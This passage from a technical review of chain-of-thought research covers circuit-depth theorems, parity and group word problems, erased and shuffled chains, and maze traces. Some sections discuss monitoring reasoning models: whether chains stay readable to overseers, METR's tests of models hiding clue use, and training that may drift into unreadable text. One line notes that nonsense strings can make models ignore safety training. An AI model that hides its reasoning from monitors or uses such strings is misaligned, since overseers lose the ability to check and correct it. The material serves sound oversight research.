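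They sketch an argument for the conjecture. A language model applies the same predictor over and over to a changing text, since each new token becomes part of the next input. The possible inputs can be divided into groups, each with its own simpler predictor. The model then acts like a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to its input to choose a predictor. If each predictor reads only a few tokens, the model solves a series of sparse problems instead of the single dense one it would face if it answered at once.

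The running-XOR chain fits this description well. Inputs with 16 tokens form one group, where the predictor takes the XOR of positions 1 and 4. Inputs with 17 tokens form another, where it takes the XOR of token 17 and position 5. Seven groups cover the whole computation. The length of the text determines the group, and within each group the predictor reads no more than two bits.

### Reusing the parts on new tasks

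If the parts in a chain are real building blocks, a model that has learned them should be able to recombine them. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this for families of tasks with T steps and D possible operations at each step, which gives Dᵀ tasks per family. For parity, a task is a choice of k relevant positions out of d, and each step XORs the current value with the bit at one of the d positions, so D = d and T = k.

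They prove that a learner can handle the whole family after training on about D ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks. The chance that a given operation never occurs at a given step is then at most 1 in 100DT. There are DT combinations of operation and step, so the learner sees all of them with probability at least 99%. It can then identify an unseen task from a few worked examples by checking which known operation fits each step. For 15 bits with seven relevant positions, the formula gives about 139 training tasks.

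The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task and an ideal learner that compares probability distributions. To test whether an ordinary transformer could do the same, Abedsoltan and colleagues gave one a series of worked examples of a parity, followed by a new input. With written steps, 122 training parities were enough for more than 95% accuracy on unseen parities with 15 bits and three to seven relevant positions. For seven positions there are 6,435 possible parities. The formula Dᵀ gives about 171 million because it counts the same set of positions in every order and allows repeats. The model did only slightly better than chance without written steps, even with just ten bits and two relevant positions, however many parities it had trained on.

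The researchers also checked whether the model identified the operation at each step. They trained a simple classifier to read the relevant position from the model's internal activity as it wrote each token. The classifier was right 91% to 100% of the time on tasks with three relevant positions. This is good evidence that the model had the information needed for each written step at that step, as one would expect from the conjecture.

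Another test showed a limit to what the model had learned. With ten bits and three relevant positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out of training every task that used position 5 in the second step. The model's accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, about chance, although it had seen position 5 in other steps. When they instead left out every task that used positions 4 and 6 together, accuracy on the missing tasks was 96.2%.

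XOR works the same way at every step, so a model with one general rule for adding a bit to the running result should have passed both tests. This model seems to have learned a separate rule for each position at each place in the chain. The theorem requires this, since it counts operations step by step. But the separate rules also suggest that the learned parts followed the layout of the training chains more closely than the structure of parity.

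The approach extends to other tasks. In one experiment, each task was a sequence of 25 additions and multiplications. There were more than 33 million possible tasks, and training on a few hundred was enough to generalise. In the parity experiments with written steps, however, the researchers supplied the correct steps both during training and in the worked examples at test time.

### From a possible chain to a model's own chain

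The theorems by Malach and by Danhofer and colleagues have the same form: for every efficiently computable function, there is some chain that a simple model can learn from enough correct examples. Conjecture 1 is about the chains that language models actually write, which could be very different. A model could leave out the hard step, as in the multiplication example, or include steps that do nothing. Malach excludes prompting of large pretrained models from his paper's scope, so his theorem guarantees nothing about the text such a model produces when asked to think step by step.

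Correct steps may also be unavailable. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that supervision on intermediate steps is hard to obtain in practice, especially at large scale. For circuits like those in the 1986 theorem, a person who has only inputs and answers generally can't work out the steps. In such cases, the universality theorem guarantees that a good training set exists but gives no way to produce it.

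The sketch for Conjecture 1 has another weakness, because any function's inputs can be divided into groups without a chain. All inputs could form one group, with the original function as its predictor, but then nothing is sparse. Alternatively, each input could have its own group, with a constant that reads nothing as its predictor.

Dividing the inputs into groups with sparse predictors does little to support the conjecture. In the running example, sorting the inputs by their bits at seven of the eight relevant positions gives 128 groups. Within each group, the parity is either the eighth bit or its opposite, so each predictor needs only one bit. But the parity is still as hard to learn in a single pass as before, and the number of groups doubles with each additional relevant position. To support the conjecture, the sketch would have to show that a chain keeps the number of groups small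 and that training can find the groups, but it assumes both.

The same problem affects the comparison with decision trees. *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (Gan, Poggio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a tree needs at least 2ⁿ leaves to compute the parity of n bits in one step. Every path has to check all n bits, because flipping an unchecked bit would change the parity but not the tree's answer. A tree that writes the running parity after each bit can stay the same size for any n. The two trees differ in size, which the sketch doesn't limit.

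Gan and colleagues built language models out of decision trees and trained them to write short children's stories. Danhofer and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration that decision trees "naturally emerge" in language models, but Gan and colleagues did not find trees inside a neural network. They also point out that their theorems concern what such trees can represent, and that learning to produce chains of thought was beyond the scope of the work.

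Danhofer and colleagues also use the word "sparse" in two ways. In their main definition, a sparse part reads few inputs. When they discuss results on learning, a sparse function is a sum of few parities. The parity of a thousand bits is a single term, so it is sparse in the second sense but not the first, and gradient descent from ordinary starting weights can't be expected to learn it. Parts that read only two or three bits are sparse in both senses, so the result about learning from separate training sets still holds for them. The ambiguity matters for the sketch because nothing there limits the predictors to a few inputs.

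### Natural language as a source of steps

Defenders of the view need a reason to think that language models have seen suitable chains, and Danhofer and colleagues look for one in ordinary text. Researchers commonly regard language as sparse, meaning that each word depends on only a few earlier ones. Large text collections also contain worked calculations, proofs and explanations as well as questions with bare answers. Training on such text could therefore supply many of the intermediate results that the theorems require, which Danhofer and colleagues suggest "may explain" the complex reasoning of current models.

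This is plausible for tasks that people often explain in writing, such as school arithmetic, but less so for a function whose steps nobody writes down. Ordinary text also comes from many writers who solve the same problem in different ways, whereas Malach assumes that one fixed predictor could have produced all the chains. Joshi and colleagues prove that this assumption matters.

In one of their settings, two sources compute the same function by different steps, and the learner is told which source wrote each chain. The first source's steps add no information beyond the answer when the answer is 0, and the second's add none when it is 1. If each source supplies chains only for the inputs where its steps add nothing, the learner receives complete, correct steps that are no more useful than the answers alone. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can then learn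 the function appreciably better than by guessing. Learning would be easy if either source supplied chains for inputs with both answers.

Real collections have a milder form of this problem. Joshi and colleagues describe MathInstruct, which combines 13 sets of worked solutions, some in prose and some as executable programs, so the style of reasoning depends on where a question came from. Developers work hard to filter such material and make its format uniform. The hardness proof uses an artificial worst case, and Joshi and colleagues mention the common criticism that such results don't reflect practical difficulty. They also prove that a learner can succeed if it requests chains in rounds, choosing the questions each time and getting all the chains in a round from one source, even if the source changes between rounds. Varied text can therefore still be useful, but a large number of correct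 steps is not enough by itself.

Danhofer and colleagues also cite as support a study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two facts internally without writing the intermediate one, though this is evidence about unwritten steps. They leave open several questions that a full version of the conjecture would have to address: how a model represents, selects and learns the smaller functions, how much intermediate supervision it needs, and whether gradient descent can discover a sparse graph without hints. They also ask which decomposition a network picks when a function has several, and why.

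## The view that written steps are working memory, readable or not

A chain may help simply by storing results that the model needs later, even if it doesn't spell out a function's parts. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, argued that a transformer has no explicit working memory and so uses its own output as an external one. Later theorems by He and colleagues show what a transformer can't do without this memory. The theorems hold for both readable and unreadable chains, so only experiments can show whether people can follow what models write.

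### Why a single pass is a shallow circuit

A circuit consists of gates joined by wires. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A circuit is shallow, as He and colleagues use the term, if its depth stays constant as the input grows and its size grows only polynomially. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each gate may read any number of inputs. A majority gate returns 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single layer. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

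A single pass of a transformer has the same shape, because the number of layers is fixed and attention can average over all positions at once, much as a majority gate does. He and colleagues start from a theorem that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023. For an input of length n, a shallow circuit can compute the whole pass if the model stores each number with on the order of log n bits.

In the running example, a running XOR of the eight relevant bits has a depth of seven, because its seven gates come one after another, while a tree of pairs has a depth of three. Both get deeper as the number of bits grows, so neither fits into a fixed number of layers for long inputs. Counting the ones takes the same small depth for any number of bits, but it only works if the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

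In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out that written tokens add depth because a late layer's result can reach an early layer only through them. Writing also lets the number of steps depend on the problem. In *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues note that a single pass has no mechanism for continuing until a search succeeds. They cite a proof that an idealised transformer with t written steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine.

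### The ceiling of a task

A model could also run a few times without a long chain, for instance by writing ten tokens or revising a draft twice. This doesn't escape the limit, because stacking a constant number of shallow circuits gives another shallow circuit. The task's ceiling bounds the accuracy of all such procedures. He and colleagues define this ceiling, for a depth d and an exponent s, as the highest accuracy that any randomised circuit of depth at most d and size at most nˢ reaches on inputs of length n.

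He and colleagues fix d and s first and then let n grow. If the circuit could instead be arbitrarily large at a given length, a lookup table would answer every input correctly and the ceiling would always be 100%. Because of this order, their upper limits on the ceiling apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and how long depends on the model.

They distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits solves every input. It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least a fixed share of long inputs, which caps its accuracy below 100%. It is maximally serial if no shallow circuit does appreciably better than guessing.

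The examples are the word problems of finite groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of an object, in which any two combine into an operation in the set and each has an inverse that undoes it. The input to a word problem is a list of n operations, and the answer is the single operation that has the same effect as carrying them out in order. Parity is the word problem of a group with two operations, "leave alone" and "flip". A chain can solve any word problem by writing the combined result after each operation, as the running XOR does for parity.

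| Group | Operations | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | turns of a dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | an even rearrangement of four objects together with a turn of a five-position dial | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5 | all 120 rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | the 60 even rearrangements of five objects | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

Turns of a dial can go in any order, so a shallow circuit only has to add them up. In S5 the order matters, but a shallow circuit can still take a partial shortcut. A rearrangement is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd otherwise, and the combined result is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. The circuit can compute this parity, rule out half the answers and guess among the remaining 60, so S5 is only average-case serial. A5 contains only even rearrangements,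 so it has no such shortcut and is maximally serial.

A shallow circuit can also do well on an inherently serial task if hard inputs are rare. Suppose nearly all inputs from A5 contain at most three operations that change anything. A shallow circuit can pick out those operations and combine them, so it is right almost every time. The task is still inherently serial because the circuit fails on some of the rare inputs that contain more.

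The ceilings for S5 and A5 depend on an unproved assumption. Circuits with two-input gates can solve any finite group's word problem in depth proportional to log n by combining operations in pairs. The problems that such circuits can solve at this depth with polynomially many gates form the class NC¹. Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of A5 is among the hardest in NC¹, so a shallow circuit for it would yield shallow circuits for the whole class. Complexity theorists generally conjecture that no such circuits exist. The version that He and colleagues use is slightly stronger, with every shallow circuit family failing at all sufficiently large input lengths.

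The assumption is only that each circuit gets at least one input wrong. To show that each circuit also does badly on random inputs, He and colleagues disguise any given input as a random one. They insert a random operation followed by its inverse between each pair of neighbouring elements in the list, then merge each inserted operation with the element next to it. The new list is completely random, but anyone who knows the inserted operations can work back from its answer to the original one. If a circuit did even slightly better than chance on random lists, its answers to many disguised copies of any input would reveal the correct answer for that input, which would contradict the assumption. Miles and Viola proved a closely related result in 2013.

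### Necessity, depth and locality

In the necessity theorem that He and colleagues prove, a model writes its chain as usual, and an experimenter then replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, random tokens or the question repeated. The theorem states that the model's accuracy is then at most the ceiling. The model ran many passes to write the chain, but the replacement discards their results. The answer therefore has the same distribution as if the model had read the question and the replacement in one pass, which is a shallow computation.

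The depth theorem asks whether a shallow procedure could have written the same chain. Suppose one produces chains whose distribution differs from the model's by η, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Swapping in these imitations lowers the accuracy by at most η. But the imitation is itself a replacement that doesn't depend on the original chain, so the necessity theorem limits the resulting accuracy to the ceiling. It follows that

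accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

For example, if a model solves 95% of long A5 problems, every shallow imitation of its chains is at least 0.93 away from them. The number of steps that build on one another must therefore grow with the length of the input. How fast it must grow is an open question, but He and colleagues conjecture that A5 needs a chain whose length is at least proportional to n/log n.

Locality concerns the answer, which the model produces in one pass after the chain ends. A shallow circuit can imitate that pass, so given the question and the finished chain, it can recover the correct answer at least as often as the model does. He and colleagues conclude that "all of the serial reasoning happens in the chain". More precisely, it happens in the passes that write the chain, each of which can perform several operations in succession and write down only the last result.

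None of the three theorems depends on how the model was trained or on the assumption about NC¹, which He and colleagues use only to give a numerical value for the ceiling of S5 or A5.

### Small transformers on word problems

To test the predictions, He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch. One group learned to write the combined result after every operation. On A5, these models solved every length up to 128 operations. When the researchers replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reached 71% to 80% accuracy on lists of 32 operations when they had their chains. Without the chains, their accuracy also fell to chance.

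Another group answered in a single pass. These models were trained on the correct running result at every position, so they had as much supervision as the first group, but they never received their own outputs as input. On A5, two-layer models tracked about the first eight operations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110, however long the list was. A single pass is therefore limited, but adding a few layers raises the limit considerably.

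One further result doesn't follow from the theorems. Four-layer models stayed at chance when they wrote only every second running result, and succeeded only when they wrote a value after every operation. The failure must come from training, because a four-layer model can combine the few operations between written values in one pass. He and colleagues take the result to show that a chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with half as many steps also grows with the input.

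### Needed for learning or needed for computing

Parity separates these two needs. A single pass at logarithmic precision can count the ones, so the necessity theorem sets no limit below 100% on how accurately a model without a chain can compute parity. He and colleagues tested this on the parity of all the input bits, with inputs of 8 to 256 bits.

| How the model was trained | How it answered | Accuracy |
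|---|---|---|
| To write the running parity | from its chain | 100% at every length |
| To write the running parity | after the chain was replaced | 49% to 51% |
| With the running parity as a label at every position | in one pass | at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
| With the answer as the only label | in one pass | 66% with 8 bits, 50% with more |

The last two kinds of model both answer in one pass and differ in their labels. Some weights can compute parity without a chain, and training usually finds them when the labels include the intermediate values, but not when they include only the answers. A written chain therefore helps with parity by bringing the intermediate values into training, and the same labels work almost as well when the model writes nothing.

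Kim and Suzuki's direct model applied its network many times in succession but had no intermediate labels, and it failed to learn parity. The models here had intermediate labels but only one pass, and most succeeded. The tasks aren't identical, since Kim and Suzuki hid the relevant positions among irrelevant ones, but both results suggest that learning parity requires extra information during training more than extra depth.

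Parity is also part of the S5 problem, where it distinguishes odd results from even ones. With running labels, many single-pass models learned this shortcut and reached the predicted accuracy of about 1/60. With only final answers as labels, models never learned it for lists of 16 to 64 operations, even after 120,000 updates. On A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100%, single-pass models trained with running labels reached only 25% on lists of 128 operations. The ceiling limits what a model can compute, but training may stop far below it.

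A5 is different because labels don't remove the need for a chain. If the assumption about NC¹ holds, a model with a fixed number of layers can't handle arbitrarily long lists, however good the supervision, so the chain supplies depth that the computation requires. Multiplication, the task on which Malach trained his network, is like parity in that it doesn't need a chain for depth. He and colleagues list it in TC⁰, along with sums of many numbers, so a sufficiently large single pass could in principle do without the written products.

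At constant precision, where the number of digits stays the same as inputs grow, parity behaves like A5. A single pass then belongs to AC⁰, the class of shallow circuits without majority gates. Håstad proved a limit on how well these circuits can do. With c standing for a constant power of log n, their best accuracy on the parity of n random bits is at most about

1/2 + 2^(−n/c).

This bound needs no unproved assumption. All three theorems apply to parity in that setting, where a model needs the chain both to learn parity and to compute it. Real models have a fixed number of digits and a limited input length, so neither idealisation describes them exactly. But counting to 256 takes only nine binary digits, and the success of the single-pass models fits the first setting.

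A drop in accuracy after a chain is replaced shows that the model relied on the chain, but not that the task requires one. In the parity experiment, models that had learned to use a chain fell to chance accuracy without it, though other models of the same size solved the task in one pass.

### Erasing and shuffling the chains of larger models

He and colleagues also tested open-weight reasoning models. They described the A5 problem as a series of rotations of an object and included the relevant parts of the table of the rotations' effects. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. No model in the Qwen3 family exceeded 3% when filler replaced the chain.

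The ceiling doesn't explain this drop, since a shallow circuit can combine four rotations. The same models fell just as far on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100%. He and colleagues report that they had wrongly expected almost no loss on those two groups. These models appear to work through the list step by step even when a shortcut exists.

For ordinary mathematics they used MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. They let each model finish its chain, edited the text and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, filler lowered the accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 60 percentage points, leaving it between 13% and 33%, highest for the largest model. On AIME, where they tested only Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell by 82 points for 2024 and 69 for 2025. Models that had undergone further reinforcement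 learning showed the same pattern, even when the rewards were random.

Nobody knows the ceiling of these benchmarks, so the losses aren't a direct test of the theorems. They do show that the models couldn't solve most of the problems in one pass. Deleting a chain also usually deletes the answer written in it, so the losses combine two effects. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chains for AIME 2024, it answered 33% of problems correctly, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of the shortened chains. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60% and 68%. The final pass seems mostly to have copied an answer already in the chain.

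Copying also explains the shuffling results. Putting the sentences of a chain in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. The experiment shuffled the sentences after the chain was complete, so their order may still have mattered while the model was writing them.

Shuffling individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing the chain. Accuracy on AIME fell to zero, although between a third and almost half of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. He and colleagues attribute this drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order, but their theory supports a weaker conclusion. They construct two transformers that write identical chains, ending in many copies of the answer. One picks the most common token, so it is always right after a shuffle. The other first checks whether the chain has its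 usual form and guesses if it doesn't. Shuffling can therefore lower accuracy because of how the last pass processes unfamiliar text, regardless of what the chain contains.

### Why the memory need not be readable

A memory only has to make sense to whatever uses it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would probably do several calculations in their head before writing a result, and they might use abbreviations that nobody else understands. Someone who read the board later could easily misread it.

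Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is the computation's state, meaning the information that the next step needs. Models store some internal values from earlier tokens to save time, but they could recompute these from the text, so only the text carries information forward. Unlike a log, a state only has to support the next step, not describe the previous ones.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it. The last is

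1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42.

The program needs the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but its output shows none of the multiplications. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, so its output would be 1, 5, 42. Levy and colleagues call it a misconception that such a list fully describes the computation.

They also reject the assumption that symbols have the same meaning in the program as they do for the reader. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work equally well, but its output would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Similarly, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could serve a purpose in a model's computation that has nothing to do with reconsidering.

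These examples show that useful chains can be incomplete or coded, but not that language models write such chains. For evidence that they do, Levy and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which models left out information that had affected their answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the strength of the evidence from many of those experiments. In them, a chain counts as unfaithful if a hint changes the model's answer and the chain doesn't mention the hint. But a chain could omit the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly.

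Levy and colleagues consider that training on huge amounts of human text may incline a model to use words in their ordinary sense, and that a private code would go against that training or take extra computation, but they leave the question open. They also doubt that one text can serve equally well as working memory and as an explanation, since the most useful state for the next step may be hard for people to read, and a clear explanation may leave out what the next step needs.

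### Does necessity say anything about meaning?

The necessity theorem applies to any code, which is an obvious objection to using it as a reason to read chains. The theorem would still hold if a model consistently swapped the names of A5's operations when writing and reading its chain. He and colleagues also extend their results to models that pass lists of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. On a serial task the content of the chain must affect the answer, but the mathematics doesn't require the chain's English sentences to have their normal meaning.

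Korbak and colleagues accept this. They argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, which follows from the architecture. They add that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought", because models learn from human language and tend to use it as people do. This second claim is an empirical one about current training methods.

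METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested something close to this second claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models from 2025 some mathematics problems that they had failed in ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer was strong evidence that the model had used the clue. Earlier tests by Anthropic had used very simple clues, such as an expert's opinion that the answer was A. METR added clues that took some working out, such as a note that the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

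METR asked each model to interpret the clues immediately, and counted a clue as requiring a chain if the model was right at most 1% of the time. METR then judged the chains by two standards. The strict standard required the chain to mention the clue, and models often failed it even with difficult clues. The relaxed standard also accepted a chain that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. A model could pass the relaxed standard while falsely claiming that it had dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, as long as it wrote out the calculation.

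Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly failed both standards, and it was unsure about those three. The written steps in these 21,272 runs were nearly always readable as well as useful. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) reports the related finding stated in its title.

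METR also had another language model predict from the chain whether the model that wrote it had used a clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. It did about as well on clues that the models could interpret in one pass, so its accuracy didn't depend on the chain being necessary for interpreting the clue. Even when a chain hid the clue, it often didn't look like a real solution to the mathematics problem.

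"Necessary" is a weaker claim here than in the theorems, because METR measured what particular models could do without a chain, not what any shallow circuit could do. Finding the length of a phrase and adding a number is a counting task, so METR's clues are closer to parity than to A5. The experiment was also artificial, because the prompt insisted that the models use the clues, which may have made them discuss the clues more openly. METR used only prompts to try to make the models hide their reasoning, and it says the results don't show whether they could have hidden it after other kinds of training.

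Korbak and colleagues expect training to weaken the link between a model's need for written steps and people's ability to read them. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the chain of thought in ordinary English, and earlier experiments suggest that the language can drift. The model would still need the steps as working memory for hard serial tasks, and the theorems would still apply, but people might no longer be able to read the steps.

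## The view that written steps are one route and need not explain the model

Sceptics also doubt the view that a chain of thought is working memory, whose content matters even when nobody can read it. They argue that writing a chain may improve an answer for reasons unrelated to the chain's apparent meaning, so people may learn little from it about how the model reached the answer. Their evidence comes from models that learned from the wrong steps, models that compute while writing rows of dots, and models whose chains omit the reason for an answer.

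### Mazes with the wrong search attached

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, wanted reasoning steps that a program could check, which is hard with ordinary English. They used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, where the answer is a path from start to goal, and took the steps from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest estimated path length from this list, moves it to a closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. The estimate is the distance travelled from the start plus the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal.

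Each operation becomes one line of the trace. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" adds the cell (1, 4) to the open list. Here "c1" means that the cell is one step from the start, and "c2" means that it is at least two from the goal.

The researchers trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and its correct path. They gave the trained model new mazes, and a checking program replayed the traces the model wrote. The program rejected a trace at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. It also rejected a trace if the model's final path differed from the one the trace had found.

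The model found a correct path through 79.9% of mazes like those in training, and 97.7% of these paths came with a valid trace. Another model, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, found a path through 56.2% of such grids, but 18.9% of its correct paths followed an invalid trace. Correct paths came with valid traces less often when the search was long. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and almost half of those correct answers came with an invalid trace.

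Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the search trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a correct path. The first three test sets contain mazes without loops, generated by different algorithms, and the last two contain cave-like grids with loops.

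| Training mazes | Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Random walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

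The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct traces or better, and far better than the model trained on paths alone. The result held for the random-wall models when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was lowest when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that the steps must be consistent in form but needn't be correct.

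Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths could raise a model's accuracy without making its traces more valid. The model trained on correct traces of random-wall grids improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on such grids, while the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on swapped traces of Wilson mazes reached 99.5% accuracy on those mazes, still without producing a valid trace. The model trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes, however, kept its validity rate at about 98% on them.

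### How far the maze results reach

The checking program is very strict, since one wrong operation makes a whole trace invalid. Each operation takes one five-token line, so a 4,000-token trace contains about 800 operations. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of error, 55% of these traces would be invalid. The final path may well be correct despite a small error in the search, so a correct answer after an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace.

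Another type of error is better evidence for the sceptics. In 8.2% of its answers across all five test sets, the model trained on correct Wilson traces searched without breaking any rule but then gave a different path from the one it had found. In another 42.6%, the search was valid and the path matched it. So after a valid search, the model gave a different path about one time in six.

The swapped traces show that a chain can be useful without describing the problem, but they don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. To find out, researchers would have to edit that model's trace and see whether the path it outputs changes. Swapped traces could help because each is a correct search of some maze, so it can teach a network which cells are neighbours and how to count distances. They could also help by giving the model thousands of extra positions at which to work on the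 path. Valmeekam and colleagues did not separate these effects.

Small models trained only on mazes may also be a poor guide to large language models, so Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters. They wrote the traces in structured English. All training mazes were of the Wilson type.

| Further training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Random walk | Random walls |
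|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which Valmeekam and colleagues regard as preliminary support for their findings. But training on paths alone did better than training on swapped traces on four of the five test sets, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct answer there came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, so that it needed only to learn the answer format. Even so, the most striking result from the small models did not appear in the large one.

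It also shouldn't carry over to parity, where the steps have to be right. In Kim and Suzuki's proof, training finds the right pair for each token because the pair's parity matches the token's value in every training example. If the chains were swapped among the examples, the two would match only about half the time, and the signal would disappear.

Multiplication seems to fall between these cases. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested it along with dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from stored solutions to smaller problems. Keeping only the numbers and symbols in the chains made little difference to accuracy. This suggests the stored results matter more than the sentences around them, which fits the working-memory view better than the sceptical one.

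### The argument against reading chains as thought

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) build a general argument on the maze results. They object to treating a chain as a record of thinking that users can inspect, but not to research on how its tokens help the model.

Kambhampati and colleagues base part of their argument on training. When developers reward only correct final answers, a chain full of mistakes that ends in the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. The company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, and the model mixed English and Chinese in its chains. Accuracy fell, they say, when DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English chains.

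They also discuss a well-known passage in which a DeepSeek model wrote "aha", which the company presented as a moment of insight. A person may say "aha" after a sudden change of mind, but the model's next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input. The word is therefore poor evidence of insight. It could still affect the answer, since one token can determine everything that follows, as the sixth value does in the running-XOR chain.

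In the maze experiments, the length of a model's trace reflected how familiar the problem was more than how hard it was, although people sometimes read length as a sign of effort. A model trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for harder Wilson mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of its trace and that of the correct one. On random-wall grids, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers removed the walls around the start and goal, which makes the problem trivial, the model solved only 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

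Kambhampati and colleagues also cite evidence from pretrained models. Bhambri and colleagues (2026) found that in question answering, models trained on incorrect steps with correct answers outperformed models trained on correct steps. Li and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on solutions with largely wrong mathematics, and it still performed much better than the original model. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with Qwen3-8B, because the improvement could come from the answers or the format.

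Bhambri and colleagues also asked people to judge different kinds of chains. Long chains from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but participants rated them lowest for interpretability. Palod and colleagues (2026) showed that people were more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct, when they saw a chain or a summary of it. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the answer itself. This is good advice where the answer can be checked, as in mazes, but many people turn to chains because they can't check the answer.

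The paper's stated position is more modest than its title. It accepts that a chain can have a meaning people understand, but holds that this may be a by-product of human text in the training data. It also says that no theory links the meaning of the steps to the answer. That is right if "meaning" is what an English reader understands, since the necessity theorem of He and colleagues holds for any code. But it is too strong if "meaning" includes the values that the steps store, because the parity proofs show how correct values help a model learn.

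As an alternative, they suggest regarding a chain as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model produces some text A such that

P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T alone).

The text need not be readable. For example, strings of apparent nonsense can reliably make models ignore their safety training. But a correct worked solution also satisfies the inequality, and so does a private code for intermediate results. The proposal describes what any useful chain does, but not which kind of chain models write.

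### Computing over dots

If a model can use a trace as extra room for computation, it might do equally well with meaningless text. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with filler tokens, placing a row of dots between the question and the answer.

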